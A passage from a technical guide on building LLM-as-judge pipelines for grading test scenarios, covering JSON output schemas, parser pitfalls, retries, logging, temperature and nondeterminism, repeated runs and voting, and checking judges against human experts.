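    "scenario": {"enum": [1, 2, 3]},
    "reason":   {"type": "string"},
    "verdict":  {"enum": ["YES", "NO", "UNCLEAR"]}
  },
  "required": ["id", "scenario", "reason", "verdict"]
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a list of allowed values. The reason comes before the verdict, as the rubric requires. A correct entry for the 48-hour fault would be:

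```
{
  "id": "FC",
  "scenario": 3,
  "reason": "With a 48-hour limit, a 72-hour-old link still gives an error.",
  "verdict": "NO"
}
```

Asking for this format in the prompt is often not enough. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested several formats on 37 models. Apart from the smallest models, nearly all reliably included a JSON object somewhere in the reply, but only a few returned the object alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the larger models, sometimes left out closing brackets.

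Some model services can enforce the schema while the model writes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) first let Gemini 2.5 Pro give its verdicts in free text, and about 24% of the replies had no readable verdict. In some of these, the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Enforcing a schema almost eliminated the failures. Ayyagari had given the model its smallest reasoning allowance, which probably caused the repetition, so 24% is a poor guide to its normal failure rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no failures even in free text.

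If nothing enforces the reply's format, the parser (the code that reads the reply) has to tolerate small deviations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a simple routine that strips formatting marks, takes the first stretch of text in curly brackets, and accepts near-miss field names such as "explanation" for "reasoning". These repairs are reasonable because they don't change the verdict.

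Changing a score is riskier. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, moves any out-of-range score to the nearest allowed value, whereas *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) rejects such scores and logs them. Rejecting is safer for specificity, because a judge that returns 7 on the scale from 1 to 5 may have used a scale out of 10, and moving the score to 5 would give a fairly good scenario a perfect score.

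A reply can also satisfy the schema and still be useless. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned valid JSON with no information in it. The schema above would accept an empty string as a reason, so the code should require some text there. The schema applies to one item at a time, so a reply with two entries for FA and none for FD would also pass. The judge in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) must return exactly one entry per criterion, on rubrics of 16 to 77 criteria, where a missing entry would be easy to overlook. For coverage, the code can also check that each line the judge quotes appears in the scenario.

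The parser may misread verdicts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, which is also part of INCORRECT. It counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers noticed because a very small model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly. Comparing the whole verdict field with the allowed values avoids this bug, and counting the verdicts after each run may reveal others. If a judge never answers NO across hundreds of faults, the parser is the first thing to check.

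### Failed calls

Calls fail because of timeouts, refusals or unreadable replies, and how a pipeline handles them affects the score. The reset scenarios detect faults A and B but miss C and D, so fault detection is 2/4. If the verdict on D were unreadable, *SaaSBench* would leave it out of both the numerator and the denominator, giving 2/3, or 67%. If the verdict on A were unreadable instead, counting it as a failure would give 1/4, or 25%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* takes this harsher approach, which makes more sense for a safety test because a false pass is worse than a false failure.

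Repeating the call avoids both distortions. Grayzel (2026) did this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* when a call returned no readable score, which happened in fewer than 2% of calls, and never filled in a score by other means. A reasonable limit is three attempts, after which the item goes to a person. The code should repeat a call only when the response has the wrong format, because a team that also repeats calls whose scores look odd is choosing the scores it prefers.

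An UNCLEAR verdict is a valid answer about a vague scenario, so unlike a failed call, it doesn't need a retry. Frequent failed calls usually mean there is a problem with the prompt or the settings. Ayyagari set each run to stop if more than 1% of the replies were unreadable.

### Scores and records

Once every item has a verdict, the code counts the verdicts. More complex formulas seem to add little. *From Structure to Validity* kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how the total was calculated. A more complex weighting scheme raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with one judge, while simple weights did best with another.

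The number of answered items should appear beside each score. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source tool for rubric grading, gives a score of 0 if no weighted criteria remain after it handles the judge's abstentions. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that case from one in which every item failed.

The log should let someone else trace any score back to its source. For each call, it needs:

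- the exact model version and the company that served it
- the temperature and reasoning settings
- the rubric version and the full prompt
- the raw reply, including those from failed attempts

A model's name alone is not enough to identify the version used, because a supplier can reassign a general name to a newer version. Old versions also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. With open-weight models, which anyone can host, the host matters too. Grayzel's calls went to a changing pool of hosting companies, which may be one reason the same judge's agreement with people varied by a few points between runs. Grayzel recommends fixing the host and recording it.

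Saving the raw replies also helps when someone finds a bug in the CORRECT/INCORRECT parser. The team can run the repaired parser on the saved text, but if the log contains only final scores, they have to pay for every call again.

### A grader for billing tests

Huang and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for Kill Bill, a subscription billing platform. Product owners wrote 100 tickets, each describing one function of the platform's API. The tickets also listed acceptance criteria and the expected successes and errors. Half covered requests that read data, and the rest covered those that create, update or delete it. GPT-4.1 then wrote a Gherkin script for each ticket.

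Three senior engineers scored the scripts on a rubric with four weighted parts. The scores below are made up to show the arithmetic:

| Part | Weight | Score out of 10 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario completeness (normal use, errors, edge cases) | 40% | 6 | 2.4 |
| Match with the acceptance criteria | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| Concerns specific to the type of request | 20% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Quality of the expected results | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
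| Total | 100% | | 6.2 |

Multiplying the total by ten gives 62%. The weights make this score mostly a measure of breadth. In principle, a script could get 0 for its expected results and still reach 90%, even though tests can't detect faults if they don't check anything.

The judge's prompt described the model as a senior quality engineer and included the same rubric, the ticket, the script, an example of the required JSON and a page of testing guidelines. For a request that reads data, the guidelines listed items such as empty responses, missing permissions and rate limits. A script could therefore lose points for omitting a test that its ticket didn't require.

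The engineers' total combined four scores, but the judge returned only a single percentage, so nobody can check whether it applied the weights. Asking the judge for the four scores and calculating the weighted total in code would have avoided this.

Huang and colleagues ran 20 judge configurations over the 100 scripts five times each, and report three measures that suit any pipeline:

- mean absolute error = average distance between the judge's score and the experts', ignoring direction
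- first-attempt completion rate = evaluations with a valid reply on the first call ÷ all evaluations
- retry-adjusted cost = cost of the evaluations ÷ first-attempt completion rate

If the experts give three scripts 80, 60 and 90 and the judge gives them 85, 50 and 90, the distances are 5, 10 and 0, and the mean absolute error is 5 points. At a completion rate of 80%, each evaluation takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 calls on average, which raises a cost of $1.00 to $1.25.

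That formula assumes that failures are spread evenly. GPT-5 Nano at high reasoning effort completed 91% of its evaluations on the first attempt, for which the formula gives about 1.10 calls per evaluation, but the model needed 1.19. Its runs varied widely, which would be consistent with four almost perfect runs and one that took nearly two calls per evaluation. A team that looks only at the average could miss a day when the judge failed often.

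Here are six of the 20 configurations. "High" and "low" refer to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Judge | Mean absolute error | Within 5 points of the experts | Completed first time | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.07 | 56.8% | 96.6% | $1.01 |
| GPT-5, high | 6.16 | 45.6% | 99.8% | $78.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.14 | 56.2% | 100% | $15.23 |
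| GPT-4.1 Nano | 8.61 | 66.8% | 99.8% | $0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low | 14.00 | 39.2% | 96.6% | $0.75 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high | 18.78 | 20.4% | 85.4% | $0.63 |

Huang and colleagues recommend GPT-4o Mini, which they describe as more accurate than GPT-5 at 1/78 of the cost. The cost difference is real, but the accuracy lead was only 0.09 points and GPT-5's own average varied by about 0.26 points between runs, so the two were equally accurate on this test. All of these models are now old, so the finding that a cheap model can match an expensive one is more useful than the ranking.

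The best judge also depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 Nano came within 5 points of the experts more often than any other configuration. But its average error was 8.61 points, so it must have missed the remaining third of the scripts by more than 15 points on average. Such errors might be acceptable for tracking a large collection of scripts, but not for deciding whether to release one feature.

The six open-weight configurations, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, had errors of 14 to 19 points. They may not be as poor at judging other tasks. On 200 mathematical proofs, Grayzel found that GPT-OSS 120B agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, at a hundredth of the cost. But those judges had a correct proof to compare with, and Huang and colleagues' judges had no equivalent.

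### Reasoning effort

Huang and colleagues say that GPT-5 models benefit from more reasoning and open-weight models get worse. Their own figures for mean absolute error are less tidy:

| Judge | Low effort | Medium | High | Cost per 1,000, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.69 | 6.64 | 6.16 | $23.57 to $78.96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.26 | 8.50 | 7.17 | $3.81 to $15.26 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.70 | 14.41 | 17.01 | $0.74 to $4.66 |
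| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.00 | 15.31 | 15.84 | $0.75 to $1.06 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.83 | 18.66 | 18.78 | $0.45 to $0.63 |

Only the full GPT-5 improved steadily. GPT-5 Mini gained almost nothing for four times the price, and GPT-5 Nano got much worse.

The task matters as well as the model, since Grayzel found that extra effort helped GPT-OSS 120B a great deal on proofs. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge has to verify steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made judgments worse. In some failures, the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

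Coverage judging could easily go wrong in that way. A judge that reasons for longer can always find another edge case, and may mark a script down for leaving out a test that nobody needs. If so, the weaker GPT-5 and GPT-OSS judges should have become harsher as effort rose, but the published errors don't show whether scores were too high or too low, so this remains a guess.

Newer models may be less sensitive to the effort setting. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten recent models marked 600 answers to difficult questions as right or wrong. Their accuracy at low effort differed from their accuracy at the default by an average of 0.1 percentage points. However, the models were given the correct answers, so they had less to work out than a judge faced with a question about a 48-hour limit and a 72-hour-old link. For the reset rubric, it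 makes sense to start at low effort and raise it only for the fault-detection part, if that improves agreement with people on a sample.

### Is an error of six points good?

Huang and colleagues don't compare their judges with the simplest alternative, giving every script the same score. If the experts gave half the scripts 80 and the other half 90, a program that always answered 85 would have an average error of 5 points, lower than that of all 20 judges. If the experts' scores were spread evenly from 50 to 100, always answering 75 would give an average error of 12.5 points, and the better judges would be clearly useful. The GPT-OSS judges would have larger errors than the fixed score in both cases.

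The experts' scores may have been bunched together. GPT-4o Mini matched them exactly on 32.6% of the scripts, which would be surprising on a 100-point scale unless both kept using the same few numbers. The article doesn't give the experts' individual scores, their average or their spread, so the missing baseline can't be calculated from it. Huang and colleagues announce a public release of the dataset. Anyone with the 100 expert scores could quickly calculate the baseline by finding the median, which is the fixed answer with the smallest average error, and averaging the scores' distances from it.

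Most of the 200 proofs in Grayzel were wrong, so a program that marked every proof wrong would have agreed with people 71.5% of the time. The best judge's 87.5% agreement is much less impressive against that baseline, which Grayzel includes in the same table as the judges' results.

An error of 6 points is also hard to interpret unless we know how far apart the experts' scores were. If the three engineers typically differed by 6 points, the best judges were about as close to them as they were to each other, but if they differed by 2, the judges were clearly worse. Huang and colleagues don't report this spread or explain how they combined the three scores into one. *Skill Coverage* (2026) used a judge to decide which of an AI agent's instructions a test had exercised. It first measured agreement between people, then compared the judge with them on 359 cases and found the same label in 318.

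Mean absolute error also doesn't show the direction of the errors, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that scores every script 6 points too high has the same mean absolute error as one that scores half of them 6 points too high and the rest 6 points too low. With a pass mark of 80, the first would pass every script that deserved 74 or more. Even accurate judges can err in opposite directions. On 124 answers where nearly all of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a right answer marked wrong, and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong answer marked right. Wrong answers marked right made up 81% of all mistakes with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy hardly changed. A team that expands its rubric should therefore check whether the judge has become stricter.

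Not knowing the direction of the error matters most for GPT-4.1, which scored scripts it had written itself. Its error of 8.14 points could mean its scores were too high or too low, and the study has no judge from outside OpenAI to compare it with.

The paper also gives no temperature for any of the 20 configurations. GPT-4o Mini's average error varied by only 0.08 points between runs, but a team using the same prompt at a different temperature might see more variation.

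## Setting the temperature and the number of runs

A judge writes its verdict one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every possible token a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The temperature, T, determines how the logits become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ sum over all j of exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model then draws a token at random with those probabilities.

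Suppose the judge is about to write the specificity score for scenario 3 of the password-reset set, where the expected result is only "an error". Its logits are 2.0 for a score of 3, 1.8 for a 4 and 0 for a 5, and all other outputs are too unlikely to matter. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, which sum to 14.44. The probability of a 3 is 7.39 ÷ 14.44, or 0.51. The table gives the results for other temperatures.

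| Temperature | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.42 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 3.72 |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0 because it would divide by zero. At that setting, model services pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

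The last column is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. At temperature 1, that is 3 × 0.51 + 4 × 0.42 + 5 × 0.07, or about 3.56 before rounding the probabilities. At temperature 0, the judge returns 3 every time, which is repeatable but hides a near tie with 4. A scenario with a logit of 2.0 for a 3 and −3 for a 4 would also get a 3, though the model gives that score a probability of 99%. Weighted scores distinguish the two cases, as long as the team always calculates them at the same temperature.

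Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so code can calculate the weighted score from a single call. This works less well when the rubric asks for the reason before the score. Once the judge has written a reason such as "the error could be any error", a 3 is almost certain. Most of the uncertainty was in which reason the judge would write, and the probabilities at the score don't include it. Averaging the scores from several runs at temperature 1 captures the uncertainty in both the reason and the score, because each run can produce a different reason.

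### The case for temperature 0

Temperature 0 makes it easier to find out why a score changed. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge wrongly credits the original scenarios with catching fault C, the 48-hour limit, in one run out of five, which raises fault detection from 2/4 to 3/4 in those runs. A tester who changes 72 hours to 25 and sees a score of 3/4 can't tell whether the edit or chance raised it. A judge that gives the same answer to the same prompt removes that doubt. Temperature 0 also helps with debugging, because a reply that the parser couldn't read will probably come back when the programmer tries again.

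Studies of test scenarios have chosen temperature 0 for these reasons. In *Reality Bites*, an early example, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and two small open models whether simulated driving scenarios were realistic. They set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable verdicts but still expected some variation, so they put each of the 576 scenarios to each model ten times.

*LLMCFG-TGen* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and closer to the password-reset example. Language models turned use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses a system) into diagrams of every possible path, then wrote a test case for each path. GPT-5.4 judged the results at temperature 0, matching each test case to the paths in a reference diagram drawn by people. The researchers say they used temperature 0 for reproducibility and fair comparison between methods.

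Many of the differences they found are large enough that a few changed verdicts wouldn't matter. When GPT-5.4 wrote the test cases, their method covered 91.1% of the paths, and simply asking the model for test cases covered 78.3%. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the writer, the figures were 89.4% and 89.6%, so a second run of the judge could easily reverse the order, even at temperature 0.

Repeating a failed call at temperature 0 may produce the same unreadable reply. If the second attempt fails in the same way, the code can raise the temperature slightly for the third and log the change.

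### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in principle the same prompt should always give the same reply. In practice the replies often differ, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but do billions of such sums, and the article includes a list of eight numbers that gives 102 different totals depending on the order.

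That alone doesn't make replies vary, because a processor could always use the same order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last digit. The test shows that the main cause isn't the chip's parallel parts finishing at unpredictable times and so adding their results in a different order each time, as was commonly thought.

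A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the sums, and therefore the order of the additions. A customer can't see or control how many others are using the service, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in the company's own test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were the same.

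Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost exactly tied, not when their logits are 2.0 and 1.8. But a judge that writes a 50-word reason before its verdict chooses dozens of tokens along the way, and any of those choices could be a near tie. Once one word differs, the rest of the reason can change too. Writing the reason first therefore gives rounding more chances to affect the verdict, but it is still worth doing because people can check the reasons.

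Teams that run an open-weight judge on their own machines can avoid the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on the same fix, in SGLang, a program for serving language models. A different chip or software version may still change the results, so the log should also record both.

Verdicts can also change because the model itself has changed, which no temperature setting prevents. Lail and Markham warn that the cloud service they used can switch between deployments of a model without telling its customers. One safeguard is to save the verdicts for about 30 scenarios and score those scenarios again every week. A few changed verdicts are normal, but if ten change in the same week, the service has probably changed something.

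### How much verdicts change

The flip rate measures this variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it for a single item as:

flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the commonest verdict ÷ all runs)

If a judge answers YES on fault C in two runs out of ten and NO in the other eight, the flip rate is 20%. But if each new run has a 20% chance of a YES, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A team that scores everything twice and counts the disagreements will therefore get a higher figure than one that calculates the flip rate, even with the same judge.

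Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, with 50 runs per question, the average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%. At temperature 0, with ten runs, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so flip rates should be lower where one answer is clearly better.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the fall in flip rate, because an uncertain verdict has fewer chances to vary in ten runs than in 50. A judge that chose between two answers by tossing a coin would have an average flip rate of 44% over 50 runs but only 38% over ten. On the other hand, some of the flips that remain at temperature 0 may come from the order of the two answers, which varied at random between runs. The paper attributes these flips to rounding and batching, but a judge that always picked the first answer would seem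 to flip constantly, even if its replies were perfectly repeatable. Such a judge would match GPT-4.1-mini's 50% flip rate on one question at temperature 0 if each order came up in five of the ten runs.

The average flip rate also doesn't show how unevenly the flips are spread across questions. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the 29 questions, but its flip rate was above 20% on another eight. Its median flip rate was 4%. Knowing which items are unstable is more useful to a team than knowing the average, because a few unstable items may account for most of the variation in a score.

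Scores on a scale vary in a similar way. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), Bohacek, Jain and colleagues had a judge score 30 replies for flattery, five times each at three temperatures. The replies had three levels of flattery, from openly disagreeable to extremely flattering, so the researchers knew the correct order.

| Temperature | Average spread of the five scores (standard deviation) | Rank correlation with the correct order |
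|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold while the ranking stayed equally good. But the correlation uses the average of the five scores, so it doesn't show that a single run at temperature 1 would rank the replies as well. The three strengths were also far apart. Two competent sets of test scenarios are much closer in quality, and a spread of a full point could easily put them in the wrong order.

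Raising the temperature makes individual verdicts less repeatable but seems to have little effect on how often they are right. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges' agreement with a fixed scoring program changed by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. The paper didn't test 0, but Lail and Markham did, and GPT-5.4 picked the best of four answers 71% to 73% of the time at every temperature from 0 to 1. A judge makes about as many mistakes per run at temperature 1 as at 0, but the mistakes are more likely to fall on different items from run to run, and averaging can remove mistakes that vary in this way.

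### Averaging several scores

In the same experiment, Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score every answer eight times and used the average. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1, but only from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0. The smaller gain makes sense, because averaging eight nearly identical scores adds little. But any gain at temperature 0 confirms that the replies weren't all the same.

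Most of the improvement came from the first few runs, and smaller models gained more. These are the figures at temperature 1:

| Judge | 1 score | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

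Part of this gain comes from the way the study treated ties. The judge gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a wrong answer. With one score per answer, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie, but with eight, only 4.5% did. If every single-run tie had been between the best answer and one other, choosing between them at random would have raised accuracy by about ten points, as much as eight runs did. The real effect would be smaller because the best answer can't have been in every tie, but a good part of the benefit may still come from having scores such as 7.4 and 7.6 instead of two 7s.

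That benefit matters for the specificity scale, which has only five levels. On a single run, a scenario that the judge usually scores 3 and one on the border between 3 and 4 may both get a 3. Averaged over many runs, their scores would be roughly 3.0 and 3.6.

How many runs this takes depends on how much the scores vary. The standard deviation of an average is the standard deviation of a single score, s, divided by the square root of the number of runs. To get within a margin m of the judge's long-run average about 95% of the time, the number of runs should be roughly:

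runs = (2 × s ÷ m)²

In the example at the start of this section, s is 0.62 at temperature 1. A margin of half a point takes (2 × 0.62 ÷ 0.5)², or about 7 runs, and a margin of a quarter of a point takes about 25. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so great precision is rarely worth aiming for.

Eight runs can cost less than eight times as much as one. Lail and Markham asked for all eight replies in one request, and the supplier charged for the prompt once, so eight runs of GPT-5.4 cost about five times as much as one. Eight runs of the mini version cost 1.2 times as much as one run of the full model and were considerably more accurate. For a team with a fixed budget, several runs of a cheap judge may therefore be a better choice than one run of an expensive one.

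### Voting on yes/no items

The coverage and fault-detection parts of the reset rubric return YES, NO or UNCLEAR. Code can't average these answers, but it can take a majority vote across runs. How much the vote helps depends on how often the judge gives its usual answer. The next table shows the chance that the majority matches that answer, assuming two possible answers and independent runs.

| How often the judge gives its usual answer | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
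|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

Voting works well for the first two rows and hardly at all for the third. Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing small samples from the 50 runs and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%.

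When the runs split six to five on an item, the rubric may be ambiguous at that point, or the scenario may leave out something the judge needs, such as the link's age, so the item probably doesn't need more runs. The code should report the split with the verdict so that someone notices it.

The paper counts a verdict as correct when it matches the majority of 50 runs, but that majority comes from the same judge. More runs give a better estimate of the judge's usual verdict, and the experiment doesn't test whether that verdict is right.

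### When the model has no temperature setting

Some reasoning models reject any request that sets a temperature, or accept only the default value. A team using one of these as a judge can't choose greedy decoding, so it has to keep everything else constant and measure the remaining variation.

The team should set the reasoning effort first, because it changes how much text the model produces before the verdict. They should set it explicitly, since a supplier can change the default. Some services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. This makes two runs more alike, but it doesn't prevent the rounding differences that come from batching.

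The wording of the prompt needs to stay the same too. Yagubyan rewrote a judging prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases, even though each verdict came from 20 runs. Tidying up the rubric between two scoring rounds could therefore change the results more than the temperature would. The scenarios should also stay in the same order within the prompt, or be deliberately reordered between runs so that the effect of order averages out.

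The generator's temperature can also affect how well the judge performs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), GPT-2 wrote answers at low, medium and high temperatures, and two small open-weight models scored them. The correlation between Llama 3 8B's scores and human ratings was 0.17 for answers written at the low temperature, 0.37 at the medium and 0.26 at the high. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.31, 0.44 and 0.18. GPT-2 is a very old and weak model, so these figures won't carry over to modern generators. But a team that changes the generator's temperature shouldn't assume that an earlier check of the judge still applies.

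Once the settings are fixed, the team can measure the remaining variation with a small trial. Scoring 20 scenarios ten times each gives a flip rate or standard deviation for each scenario, which the team can use to choose the number of runs from the formula or voting table above. Before the trial, the team must turn off response caching, which returns a saved reply when the same prompt is sent again. Otherwise, the judge will run only once per scenario and its scores will look perfectly repeatable.

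It isn't clear how much reasoning models gain from repeated runs. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off throughout, and they point out that reasoning may reduce the variation that averaging removes. Each extra run also costs more with reasoning on, since the supplier charges for the reasoning every time. A team might find that three runs are enough, or that one run at higher reasoning effort does as well.

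### One run or several

One run at temperature 0 is the better choice for seeing what changed, such as when testing the prompt and the parser, checking the scenarios after each edit, or watching for changes in the model. It is also enough when the differences between sets are large, for example when one set covers one of five obligations and another covers all five.

Several runs at temperature 1 are better when a decision depends on the score and the result could be close, such as when a set is near the pass mark or two generators have similar scores. For specificity, three runs give most of the benefit, and eight are worthwhile if half a point would change the decision.

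For yes/no items, the team can save money by adding runs only where the judge disagrees with itself:

1. Run each part three times at temperature 1.
2. Accept the items on which all three runs agree.
3. Run the parts that contain the other items eight more times, for 11 in total.
4. Accept an answer that at least nine of the 11 runs gave, and send the rest to a person.

The figure of nine is a choice, and a stricter team could require ten. The shortcut in step 2 also lets some doubtful items through, because three runs agree about a quarter of the time even when the judge is split 55 to 45 on an item. Obligation 4, which keeps Ana's link from opening Ben's account, is important enough to get all 11 runs from the start.

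### Repeatable but wrong

A repeatable score isn't necessarily a valid one, whether it comes from one run at temperature 0 or from the average of many.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0 on pairs of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable, scoring above 0.95 on a measure where 1 means identical verdicts every time. A judge could score 1 by always choosing the first answer, and both of these models had a strong position bias. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62 or 63%.

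Changing the temperature doesn't remove this bias. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts contradicted each other. The rate barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, it was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. When they ran the full test on the Qwen model ten times, its overall inconsistency score varied by only about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stable overall score is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are reliable.

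Agreement between several versions of a judge can mislead in the same way. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) compared human scores of students' performance with those of eight model raters. The four raters based on smaller models agreed well with one another (intraclass correlations from 0.60 to 0.81), but their correlations with the human raters were below 0.20. The raters based on larger models had correlations of 0.41 to 0.57 with the human raters, whose correlation with each other was 0.45.

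A high success rate can be uninformative if every item has the same right answer. All 576 driving scenarios in the study by Wu and colleagues were realistic. GPT-3.5 called them realistic 79.5% of the time, but a program that printed "realistic" for every input would have scored 100% and given the same answer in all ten runs. A test of a judge for the reset rubric should therefore include both faults that the scenarios catch and faults that they miss.

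The 48-hour fault is a good one to include. A judge that treats any expired link as enough to expose a wrong time limit will return YES in all 11 runs, and the unanimous vote will make the wrong answer look reliable. The team can count the verdict as a mistake only after someone has worked out, independently of the judge, that the right answer is NO.

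## Checking the judge against human experts

Anyone can check whether the reset scenarios catch the 48-hour fault by working through the hours. Other verdicts, such as whether two careful testers could read a step differently, take more judgement, and the best available standard for those is what experienced people decide. To check the judge, the team draws a sample, has two experts score it without seeing the judge's verdicts, and measures how well the experts agree with each other before comparing the judge with them.

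### Drawing the sample

A random sample usually contains too few bad scenarios. Suppose a judge has accepted 950 of a team's 1,000 scenarios and rejected 50. A random sample of 100 would include about five of the rejected ones. A stratified sample divides the collection into groups and takes a fixed number from each, so the team could take 50 accepted scenarios and all 50 rejected ones.

The team then has to weight the results. Say the experts reject 5 of the 50 scenarios the judge accepted and 40 of the 50 it rejected. Within the sample, the judge caught 40 of 45 bad scenarios, or 89%. But each accepted scenario in the sample stands for 19 in the collection, so the five misses stand for 95. In the whole collection, the judge caught 40 of about 135 bad scenarios, or 30%.

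Generator and product area are also useful groups, because a judge that does well on login pages may do badly on billing. Coverage and fault detection are scored for a set of scenarios as a whole, so to check those scores the team should sample complete sets with their requirements. Twenty sets with five obligations each give 100 coverage verdicts, but these are weaker evidence than 100 unrelated verdicts, because a judge that misreads one requirement may get all five of that set's verdicts wrong.

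The experts need to know both the subject and testing. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had language models take the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that rules on public procurement appeals. Model judges often gave different marks from the official examining committee, which a panel of general readers might not have noticed.

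Both experts score every item in the sample, using the same rubric as the judge, including the UNCLEAR option. They work separately and don't see the generator's name or the judge's verdicts and reasons. An expert who has just read the judge's fluent explanation of why the scenarios test expiry may not check the hours. Each expert should also score scenarios from every generator, because otherwise a strict expert could make one generator look worse than it is.

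### Agreement between the experts

If the experts disagree with each other, a disagreement with the judge is hard to interpret. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, therefore starts with how reliably people apply the criteria, then turns to whether the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another. Many published comparisons would have trouble showing that their human raters are reliable. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that agreement between human raters often falls below the usual thresholds, and that existing benchmarks don't record whether a person would give the same answer twice. Having each expert rescore ten items two weeks later would provide that information with little extra work.

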